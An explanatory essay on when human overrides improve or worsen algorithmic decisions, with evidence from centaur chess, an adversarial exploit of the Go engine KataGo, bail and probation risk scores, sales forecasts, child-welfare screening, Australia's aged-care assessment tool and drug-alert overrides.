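The Freestyle Battle of 2014 had 30 invited entrants, who all played each other and could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Anson Williams and his helpers won with 20½ points from 29 games, as The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) records. After 18 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and unaided engines. His figures give these results for the centaurs:

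| Centaur's colour | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points. Centaurs had White, which has a slight advantage because it moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played each colour equally often and scored at the same rates, their advantage would have been about 30 points. Even that could be partly luck, since only 37 of the games had a winner.

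The centaurs' advantage also depended on their opponent's engine and hardware. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on powerful computers with 16 or 20 processor cores. The centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22 against Cryptic, but scored 58% against all the other engines. So a good engine on expensive hardware could already match the average centaur, although many of those centaurs used cheaper machines.

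Nearly all the centaurs' wins came when they played White, which suggests that they gained most from preparing openings. Nickel concluded that their advantage almost vanished when the opening did not leave them with a better position.

### Why each contribution shrank

By 2017 computers had taken over much of the opening preparation. Thomas Zipproth, who used a computer to compile the opening book Cerebellum, wrote that since about the end of 2015 he had been able to solve almost every problem position by adding more calculated moves. He made exceptions for very closed positions, fortresses and some endgames, but said they came up too rarely to matter much.

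Faster computers made it less important to divide up computing time well. A human who points an engine in the right direction can make a big difference if the engine would otherwise need 80 minutes to find a move, but can save at most ten seconds if it would need only ten. Nickel noticed in 2014 that ordinary four-core machines were solving endgames that had recently required better hardware.

Choosing between engines also became less useful as more entrants relied on Stockfish and as the best engines made fewer mistakes. Two engines can still recommend different moves, but when both moves are good enough to draw, it doesn't matter which one the human picks.

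Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, although nobody has proved it. As engines get closer to playing without mistakes, a human partner has less to improve. Suppose an engine wins five games in 100, loses five and draws 90. A human partner who turned all five losses into draws would raise its score from 50% to 52.5%, a gain of only about 17 Elo points. Draws made up about 67% of games in the 2014 Freestyle Battle and 89% in a comparable tournament in 2017.

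Correspondence chess had the same problem. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and players have days for each move, so they have far more time than in freestyle to compare engines and explore unusual ideas. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in 2022, but by then the great majority of games in the finals ended in draws. These results cannot show how much the humans add, because no engine enters the championship alone.

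### Did engines overtake centaurs in 2017?

People often say that engines playing alone now beat human–engine teams. Some date the change to 2017, possibly because of two events that year.

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it convincingly defeated world-champion programs in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its chess opponent was the engine Stockfish. Neither engine had human help, so the match did not show whether a human could have improved the play of either.

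The other event, a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, is better evidence because centaurs and engines played in it together. Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, rated the entrants on their performance over about 20 rounds. Ozymandias, himself a competitor, left out forfeited games and changed some results that he thought were due to accidents such as mouse slips. These were the leaders among those with at least ten games:

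| Entrant | Who chose the moves | Rating | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 2600 | 85% |
| Soloman | Engine | 2594 | 85% |
| Thomas A. Anderson | Human | 2589 | 90% |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Human | 2588 | 90% |
| Regina H. Milch | Human | 2587 | 89.5% |

These ratings can be compared with each other because the entrants belonged to one pool, but not with the ratings of human grandmasters or the figures above 3500 that engine lists give for Stockfish, which come from other pools.

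Zor's lead over the best centaur was 11 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 51.6%. Turning a single draw into a win would have raised a player's rating by about 17 points, so the order of the top five means very little. Soloman, for example, tied for first place in the tournament, but Ozymandias later ranked its performance 17th in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of the event. Thomas A. Anderson complained in the same discussion that he had finished third only because of the tie-break rules.

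A fairer comparison is possible because some entrants switched between the two ways of playing. In Ozymandias's list, seven players have at least five games of each kind:

| Player | Rating as centaur | Rating with engine alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 2560 | 2496 | +64 |
| Harry Potter | 2558 | 2501 | +57 |
| MateInFour | 2529 | 2520 | +9 |
| PublicEnemyN1 | 2481 | 2486 | −5 |
| McDermont | 2545 | 2575 | −30 |
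| Suzy | 2445 | 2481 | −36 |
| Newton296 | 2461 | 2546 | −85 |

Three players did better when they chose the moves themselves, and four did better when they left the engine alone. The average difference is about four points in the engine's favour, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few games. The players chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they were doing badly, but the comparison is between results from the same person, probably using mostly the same equipment.

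The 2017 results therefore support the claim that engines had caught up with centaurs. They do not show that engines had pulled ahead.

### A useless human and a harmful one

A human partner is useless if the team scores the same as its engine would alone on the same computer, and harmful if the team scores less. People who say that engines "beat" human-engine teams often don't distinguish between these two claims.

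In principle, a human-engine team never has to play worse than its engine, because the human can play whatever the engine recommends. A human who makes the team worse must be overruling the engine wrongly or using it badly, and could stop doing either. If the human merely adds nothing, more discipline would not make them useful.

Having a human operate the programs did centaurs some harm. Nickel points out that they lose time running their programs and entering moves, while an engine playing alone can keep calculating during its opponent's turn. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, by the player Ozymandias, lists mouse slips, missed games and other accidents that changed the final standings of the 2014 tournament. Such accidents matter more as play improves. If two strong engines draw nine games in ten, one mouse slip can decide a tournament, and Zipproth warned in 2017 that these human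 errors would dominate the results if nothing were done about them.

There is much less evidence that humans chose worse moves. Competitors disagreed about whether humans still helped. Jef Kaan, a correspondence player, thought he played better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and pick an aggressive move when several engines gave him a choice. In the forum discussion, Ozymandias agreed that a centaur was still slightly better than an engine, but thought the difference was so small that playing as one had become a matter of style. Patrik Schoupal, who played as EtaoinShrdlu, was among the best centaurs and had good reason to want humans to matter. Yet in a message that Ozymandias and others debated, he wrote that engines could now draw by themselves and that humans could no longer suggest anything the engines had not already seen. He was claiming that humans no longer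 helped, not that they made the moves worse.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the stronger claim, in the LessWrong comment *gwern about centaurs*, that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade and that the human was bound to become "a net liability". If the era began in León in 1998, the 2014 results fit poorly with the first part of that claim, since centaurs were still scoring 56% against engines 16 years later. The second part is reasonable for a person who keeps overruling a nearly perfect engine, because almost every override that changed the result would be a mistake, but a sensible centaur would respond by overruling the engine less.

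Most claims about centaurs since 2017 are inferences. Engines have become much stronger, especially after Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020 to evaluate positions, so a human probably has even less to add in 2026. But Infinity Chess, the server that hosted the 2014 and 2017 tournaments, later suspended its site, and the best direct evidence is now nine years old. A proper test would give centaurs and engines the same hardware and opening books. It would also need thousands of games, because at these draw rates a few hundred would be too few to detect a difference of ten points.

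### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein worked around the shortage of contests by simulating the human player. They used Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to play like a strong club player, rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned entirely by playing against itself. If both recommended the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose between the two moves.

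The first experiment paired Maia with a version of Leela that was slightly weaker. Each team played 1,000 games against a limited version of Stockfish, with these scores:

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team managed by a weak setting of Stockfish | 47.8% |
| Team managed by the best setting of Stockfish | 50.1% |
| Team managed by a trained network | 54.4% |
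| Team managed by an "oracle" | 79.9% |

Choosing between Leela and Maia at random gave a score between theirs, so the gain came from choosing well, not from mixing styles alone.

Chess skill helped the manager only up to a point. At its deepest setting, Stockfish would have scored 94.2% playing the games itself, but the team it managed did not get above about 50%. The researchers think this happened because Stockfish judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. It would choose a move that led to a win with perfect follow-up, which Maia or Leela then failed to play.

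The trained network's input was only the position, not the moves Maia and Leela had recommended. It had learned from the results of earlier games which engine to choose in which kind of position. The researchers found signs that it had learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack, but no evidence that it was predicting the engines' moves. They also tried to explain its choices in terms a player would recognise, such as the number of pieces, pawn structure and king safety. No single feature explained much, and a simple weighted sum of them chose the same engine every time, so a human centaur could not have learned this skill from a short list of rules.

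In three further experiments, Leela was stronger than Maia, by a wider margin each time, and Stockfish became stronger to match. These experiments more closely resemble a person working with a modern engine. Both the trained network and Stockfish still improved on Leela alone when the gap was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps.

The oracle did improve on Leela in all three. It played out both recommended moves against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one that led to a better result, which no real player could do. It seldom chose Maia's move, but those few choices helped a lot. A much weaker partner can therefore make valuable suggestions, but only in a few positions, and neither of the realistic managers could identify those positions. The study used no human players. Maia and Leela also suggested moves without looking ahead, which made Leela much weaker than a normal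 engine and probably left more for Maia to correct.

Programs outside the laboratory now also do the selecting that centaurs used to do by comparing Stockfish with Houdini. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a system that Tom Zahavy and his colleagues at DeepMind built from up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play differently. When one approach got stuck, the system switched to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and was better at puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for engines.

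### The blind spot in Go

Computers surpassed the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and Gwern thinks the period in which a human could have helped a Go engine lasted at most a year. But a few years later, people found a way to beat some of the strongest engines.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues discovered a weakness in KataGo, a leading Go engine, by training a program solely to beat it. They report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was stronger than any human. The program did not play Go well, and Shoresh and Loewenstein note that humans could easily defeat it. It won by drawing KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged.

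In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacking program let KataGo connect its stones in a large ring around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People could learn this tactic too, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

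Attempts to remove the weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. An engine can evidently learn to handle many examples of a trap without learning the general idea, which a human grasps after seeing it a few times.

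This is the best evidence from any game that a person can understand something that a vastly stronger program misjudges, but it falls well short of showing that people could improve the program's moves. As KataGo's opponent, Pelrine could choose which kind of position to aim for and needed only one weakness he could exploit every time. A human partner has to deal with whatever positions come up and recognise the few in which the engine is wrong. Also, a program discovered the ring by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Nobody found it by watching KataGo play and noticing a mistake.

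A partner who knew about the ring could overrule KataGo whenever one began to form, and would usually be right. Such rings hardly ever appear in normal games, so the partner would add almost nothing to KataGo's results there, but could decide a game against an opponent who was deliberately building one.

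## Officials who overrule risk scores, 2007–2026

Chess engines became so strong that their human partners had little left to correct. The scores that courts and probation services use to predict crime are much weaker, so an official who knows facts the score leaves out should have more to add. Researchers can also count the overrides these agencies record and check what the people assessed did afterwards.

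### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Ontario's prison and probation staff use a checklist, the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision, to put each person in a risk category, which they may then change. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) covers 40,539 people. Staff changed the category for 15.4% of them, and 94.1% of those changes were to a higher-risk category. The adjusted categories were generally worse than the original ones at predicting who would offend again.

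Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people whom US federal probation officers assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. The officers scored each person on 15 items, and the total placed the person in one of four risk categories, which determined how closely officers would supervise them. Overrides were supposed to be rare under judicial policy, and each one needed a supervisor's approval. Officers overrode 27,480 scores, or 10.6%, and about 99% of these overrides moved the person to a higher risk category.

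To measure predictive validity, meaning how well a score separates people who later do something from those who do not, Cohen and colleagues used a figure called the AUC. Take one person who had a new arrest within two years and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the first was in the higher category, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the results for the people whose scores the officers overrode:

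| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original category | AUC of adjusted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy reason | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the damage came from the overrides for sex offences, which policy allowed for anyone with such a conviction. Officers put 93% of these people in the top category, so the adjusted category barely distinguished between them. Few of these overrides can have been based on anything an officer noticed about a particular person. The policy's supporters doubted that a general score worked well for sex offenders and worried about public safety. The study counted any new arrest, so it can't show whether the policy helped prevent the rarer, more serious crimes it targeted.

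The discretionary overrides are a better test of judgment, and they reduced the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers had to give reasons for them, most often drug or alcohol problems (25.1%), mental health problems (14.2%), failure to comply with supervision (12.4%) and a violent history (12.4%). The score already included some of these factors, so officers who raised someone's category because of them counted them twice.

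Of the people with overrides, 15.0% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone assessed. Part of this gap was unavoidable because officers couldn't raise anyone already in the top category. If an upward override counts as correct when a new arrest follows, precision was about 15% and the break-even ratio was about 5.7.

That way of counting is unfair if close supervision prevents crime. An officer might correctly judge that someone is dangerous, supervise him closely, and so prevent the offence that would have confirmed her judgment. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted categories. But both figures describe the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal whether or not the supervision had worked.

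An earlier, more informative study of 58,524 federal cases found that people whom officers had moved to another risk category reoffended about as often as others with the same original category. Either the officers had not picked out riskier people and the extra supervision made little difference, or they had and the supervision cancelled out the extra risk.

Other studies also found lower predictive accuracy after overrides. In Guay and Parent's study of 3,646 people in Canada, staff lowered more risk levels (144) than they raised (93), and the AUC among these cases still fell. McCafferty found a decline among 11,008 young people in Ohio, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

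Fear of blame is one plausible reason officers mostly raise risk levels. An officer who lowers someone's category may have to explain a later crime, but nobody will know if she raises it needlessly. Research on bail judges is consistent with this. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because a judge who follows one has less to lose if the defendant misbehaves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, while misconduct hardly changed.

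### Recovering the outcomes that bail judges prevent

Researchers who study probation can observe an outcome for nearly everyone, because people on probation are free. In their study of bail, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system rated each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of all cases. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release. Many of that 12% stayed in jail because they couldn't pay the bail the judge had set.

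To find out how the algorithm would have done by itself, the researchers needed to know what the misconduct rate among all defendants below a given risk score would have been if all of them had been released. They could estimate this because judges took turns covering the court around the clock, so the judge a defendant faced depended mostly on when he arrived. Among defendants from the same shift, each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, and the average risk of those below any given score was about the same for every judge.

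No judge had released everyone below that score, so the researchers estimated the result. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the share of these defendants the judge had released and the share of those released who had missed court or had a new arrest. They then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where it reached 13.8%. This is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had made every decision, which would have meant releasing about 84.5% of all defendants.

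The researchers repeated the procedure with other cut-off scores to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For example, a judge who released 84.5% of her defendants and saw 16% of them misbehave would be 2.2 points worse than the algorithm. Finally, they adjusted for chance, because a judge with few cases might look good or bad through luck.

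On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rate. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with the algorithm changed little when the researchers changed their assumptions. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assumed nothing about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91%, so the result doesn't seem to come from judges concentrating on the most serious crimes. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

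The claim about judges doing worse than chance is weaker. Allowing for sampling error, the share who did so could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The claim also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released. Since the rate was 15.9% among the 83% who were released, that estimate implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and so that judges were jailing the safer people. But the estimate could be off by two points either way, which would put the figure for detained defendants anywhere from zero to about 20%.

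The score was not very powerful. At its own release rate, it reduced misconduct from the 14.7% expected under random release to 13.8%. Most of these judges did worse than this fairly weak score, which makes their overrides look worse than if they had fallen short of an excellent one.

### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges lasted. Angelova and colleagues estimated how well each of the 54 judges with enough cases performed in the first and second halves of their cases. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, which would be very unlikely if the good judges had only been lucky.

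The better group included every judge except those the data marked as at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, so some of its members may have been slightly worse. As a group, they had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' rates were 3.5 points higher. The better judges were no more experienced and overrode the algorithm no less often. Sex, race, party and having a law degree made no clear difference. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

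The researchers also built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, just as most of Goldberg's psychologists had been less accurate than the equations that imitated them. The better judges are an exception to Goldberg's result, and their advantage over the weaker judges evidently came from something outside the facts in the score.

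The judges had little private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The report gave the defendant's address and telephone number, details of the charges and, in about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer's note of an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness.

The two groups used this information differently. Weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing than the better judges to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor on the report, although those facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health,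 drug problems and money when deciding whether to require cash bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

Weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. In the four shifts after someone on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Across all judges, the drop was ten points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not measurably fall.

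Release conditions may explain part of the difference. Better judges relied less on cash bail and more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems, supervision, or no contact with the victim. If these conditions changed how defendants behaved, the defendants a judge released could have a lower misconduct rate than those the algorithm would have released, even if the judge was no better at telling who was dangerous. The method assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him, so it can't separate the effect of the conditions from better prediction.

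The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the better ones and let only them override the score, even though the average judge had hundreds of cases. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback and adding to the algorithm the information that the better judges used.

### Stricter supervision in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in the US state of Georgia, seems at first to contradict the research on probation. Parole officers receive a risk score from 1 to 10 that corresponds to a recommended level of supervision (standard, high or specialised), but they can choose a different level. The study covered 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 of them and more lenient supervision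 for 941.

| Decision | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the score | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter than the score | 1,254 | 55% |
| More lenient than the score | 941 | 63% |

After adjusting for various differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with reoffending rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides made no clear difference.

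These figures don't show that officers predicted crime better than the score did. Suppose closer supervision lowers a parolee's chance of a new arrest by six percentage points. If 100 parolees each have a 60% chance and an officer picks 15 of them at random for closer supervision, their chance falls to 54%. Her group will have a lower arrest rate than the rest, although she has predicted nothing. Another officer might correctly identify 15 people whose chance is 66% when everyone else's is 60%. Closer supervision lowers their chance to 60%, so her group will have about the same arrest rate as everyone else, and her overrides will look useless.

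The AUC has the opposite problem, because if supervision prevents a crime, a correct upward override looks like a false alarm. The Georgia and federal results can therefore both be accurate. The federal study tested whether the adjusted categories ranked people correctly, while the Georgia study tested whether people reoffended less when officers supervised them more closely.

It is also uncertain how much of the Georgia result was due to supervision. Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but their main estimates compare parolees who received an override with those who did not, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. They argue that officers chose stricter supervision for people with more violent records, who would be expected to reoffend more, so the true benefit may be larger than the estimate.

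Their data suggest that the bias could also be in the opposite direction. People under stricter overrides were about a year older than those whose officers followed the score, and had fewer previous arrests for drugs, property crimes and felonies overall. These differences would normally predict fewer new arrests of any kind. Closer supervision might also have sent more people back to prison for breaking parole rules, leaving them less opportunity to commit new crimes. Powell works for the department that supervises these parolees, and the study was a working paper in 2023.

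The result for lenient overrides is puzzling if supervision strongly reduces reoffending, because people who received less of it should have reoffended more. The officers may have picked people who didn't need supervision, which would take skill and free up time for other cases. Or supervision may have had little effect on anyone, in which case the benefit of stricter overrides came mostly from which people received them. The estimates are also imprecise enough that reoffending could have risen by up to about four points after a lenient override.

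A better test would give each district a fixed number of places under close supervision. In districts chosen at random, officers would decide who gets the places, and in the rest the places would go to the people with the highest risk scores. If the districts where officers chose then had fewer crimes in total, the officers' choices would be preventing more crime than selection by score.

### Hiring managers and sales forecasters

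Managers who override hiring tests have a record much like that of the weaker judges. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, measured by how long the workers stayed. In the bail study, by contrast, frequent overriders were no worse than the rest. A manager who judged applicants better than the test would make many exceptions and have better hires, so the result suggests that such managers were uncommon in these firms.

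Sales forecasts provide some of the best evidence that people can improve on a formula. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's forecast. At three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Sales forecasts also avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because a company learns how much it sold whichever forecast it used.

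Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse, probably because people made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones just to tinker. Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction. The forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about sales. A company with such a record could drop the small adjustments and ask for a written reason before anyone raised a forecast.

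These results help answer a question Meehl's successors left open, which is whether people do better when they depart from a formula only for a clear "broken leg," a decisive fact the formula leaves out. Larger adjustments did more good, and the size of an adjustment is a rough guide to how strong the person's reason was.

### When the score was miscalculated

In most of these studies the score worked as designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault let researchers see what people do when the score malfunctions.

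Since 2016, child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have received a risk score from 1 to 20 with reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and they decide whether to send an investigator. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff had sometimes seen a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. It found that staff had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

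They managed this without knowing about the fault. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. Like the American duty officers who checked NORAD's missile counts against the sensors in June 1980, they had information that the fault had not affected.

The study compares staff decisions with a correctly calculated score, which is still only a prediction about a child. It therefore shows that staff could partly compensate for a broken calculation, but the bail study gives reason to doubt that they could improve on one that worked. A right to override can still be worth having to protect against faults, even if it slightly lowers accuracy when the system is working. Its value depends on how often the system breaks and how quickly its operators would otherwise notice.

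### Australia's aged-care algorithm

On 1 November 2025 Australia ended human overrides in deciding how much help older people receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), two algorithms then determine the person's funding level and priority in the queue. The assessor can't replace either result, even if it seems clinically wrong. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as rules-based, and the health department says it is not AI.

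Assessors had expected to make the final decision. According to HelloCare (2025), official guidance from May 2025 allowed them to adjust the tool's results, and the tool was designed with override buttons. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guidance. Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials preparing notes on the override on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the change.

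Families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the aged care assessment tool by mid-April 2026, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, had defended the tool in February, telling Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026).

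Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for a review of assessment results also rose nearly sixfold. This increase does not show how often the algorithm was wrong.

Several public bodies took up the issue. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the problems that too often sped up older people's decline. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in April.

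In June, the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The bill would let assessors change results they judged inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool had been used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed it by early July, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. By October it was still stalled in the House of Representatives, and the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accused the government of blocking it.

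The government preferred to let the department reconsider and decide disputed cases, and from July assessors could refer results they thought wrong to it. On 6 October the department published some of the rules behind the calculations, and ten days later the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances. This route is expected to start in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

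The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in a report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had run the system unreasonably. He recommended changing the law so that assessors could correct results themselves. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The proposed override's value would depend partly on those qualifications.

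In late November a Senate committee also called for clinicians to be able to override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). That month, assessors could still only refer a result to the department. Ministers have promised an independent review of the assessments in the first half of 2027.

Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether removing the override made decisions better or worse. The Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy. Opposition politicians say in The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that officials admitted the current algorithm was not tested live before launch. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for funding, but that figure mainly reflects the length of the queue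 and can't show how many of them the algorithm had ranked too low.

Australia could have produced a rare comparison between a system that people may override and one that they may not. But the override rule, the funding levels and the law all changed on the same day, so a simple comparison of results before and after November 2025 would not separate their effects. Assessors may also have learned to influence the result through the answers they enter, which would hide some of their disagreement with the algorithm.

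The department could still collect better evidence without changing the law by asking assessors to record the funding level they would choose before they see the tool's result. It could then follow both the people for whom assessor and tool agreed and those for whom they differed. If people whom assessors wanted to place higher went on to have more falls, hospital stays or moves into nursing homes than others at the same funding level, the assessors would have seen a need that the tool missed.

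## Clinicians who overrule alerts and AI, 2006–2026

Doctors can usually overrule their software, and they often do. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, a program checks the order against the patient's record and may warn, for example, that the drug interacts badly with another or that the dose is too high. The doctor then changes the order or dismisses the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors dismissed between 46% and 96% of these alerts.

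In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians went back over some of the dismissals, compared the doctor's reason with guidelines and the patient's record, and decided whether it was appropriate. They approved between 29% and 100% of dismissals, depending on the study. The type of alert also mattered:

| Type of alert | Share dismissed | Share of dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
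| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

In two studies of intensive care units that began in the summer of 2016, reviewers approved 82% of the dismissals of drug interaction alerts in one study and none in the other. Such differences probably arise in part because hospitals show different alerts and reviewers apply different standards.

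### Why a high override rate can be right

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 50 warn of a real danger. A careful doctor heeds 40 of the real warnings and 60 of the false ones, and dismisses the other 900. She is right in 890 of those 900 dismissals, or 99%, even though an override rate of 90% sounds reckless.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts warn of real dangers. A doctor who dismisses all 1,000 without reading them is right 95% of the time. That is nearly as precise as a colleague who misses only ten of the dangers, though he misses all 50. His record looks good because real dangers are rare, as did the records of the officers who rejected nuclear warnings. To tell the two doctors apart, reviewers would also have to check the alerts that doctors accepted, but the figures Poly and colleagues collected cover only the dismissals.

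Even highly precise alerts may not be precise enough. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers examined 496 dismissals by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (28.5%), a dangerous drug reaction called serotonin syndrome (21.5%), and heart damage (16.5%).

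With 68% of dismissals correct, dismissing these alerts reduced overall harm only if obeying a needless warning does at least about 0.47 times as much harm as ignoring a real one. Obeying a needless warning often means just a second-choice drug or an extra blood test. If ignoring a real warning is 20 times as harmful, doctors need to be right in more than 95% of their dismissals to reduce overall harm.

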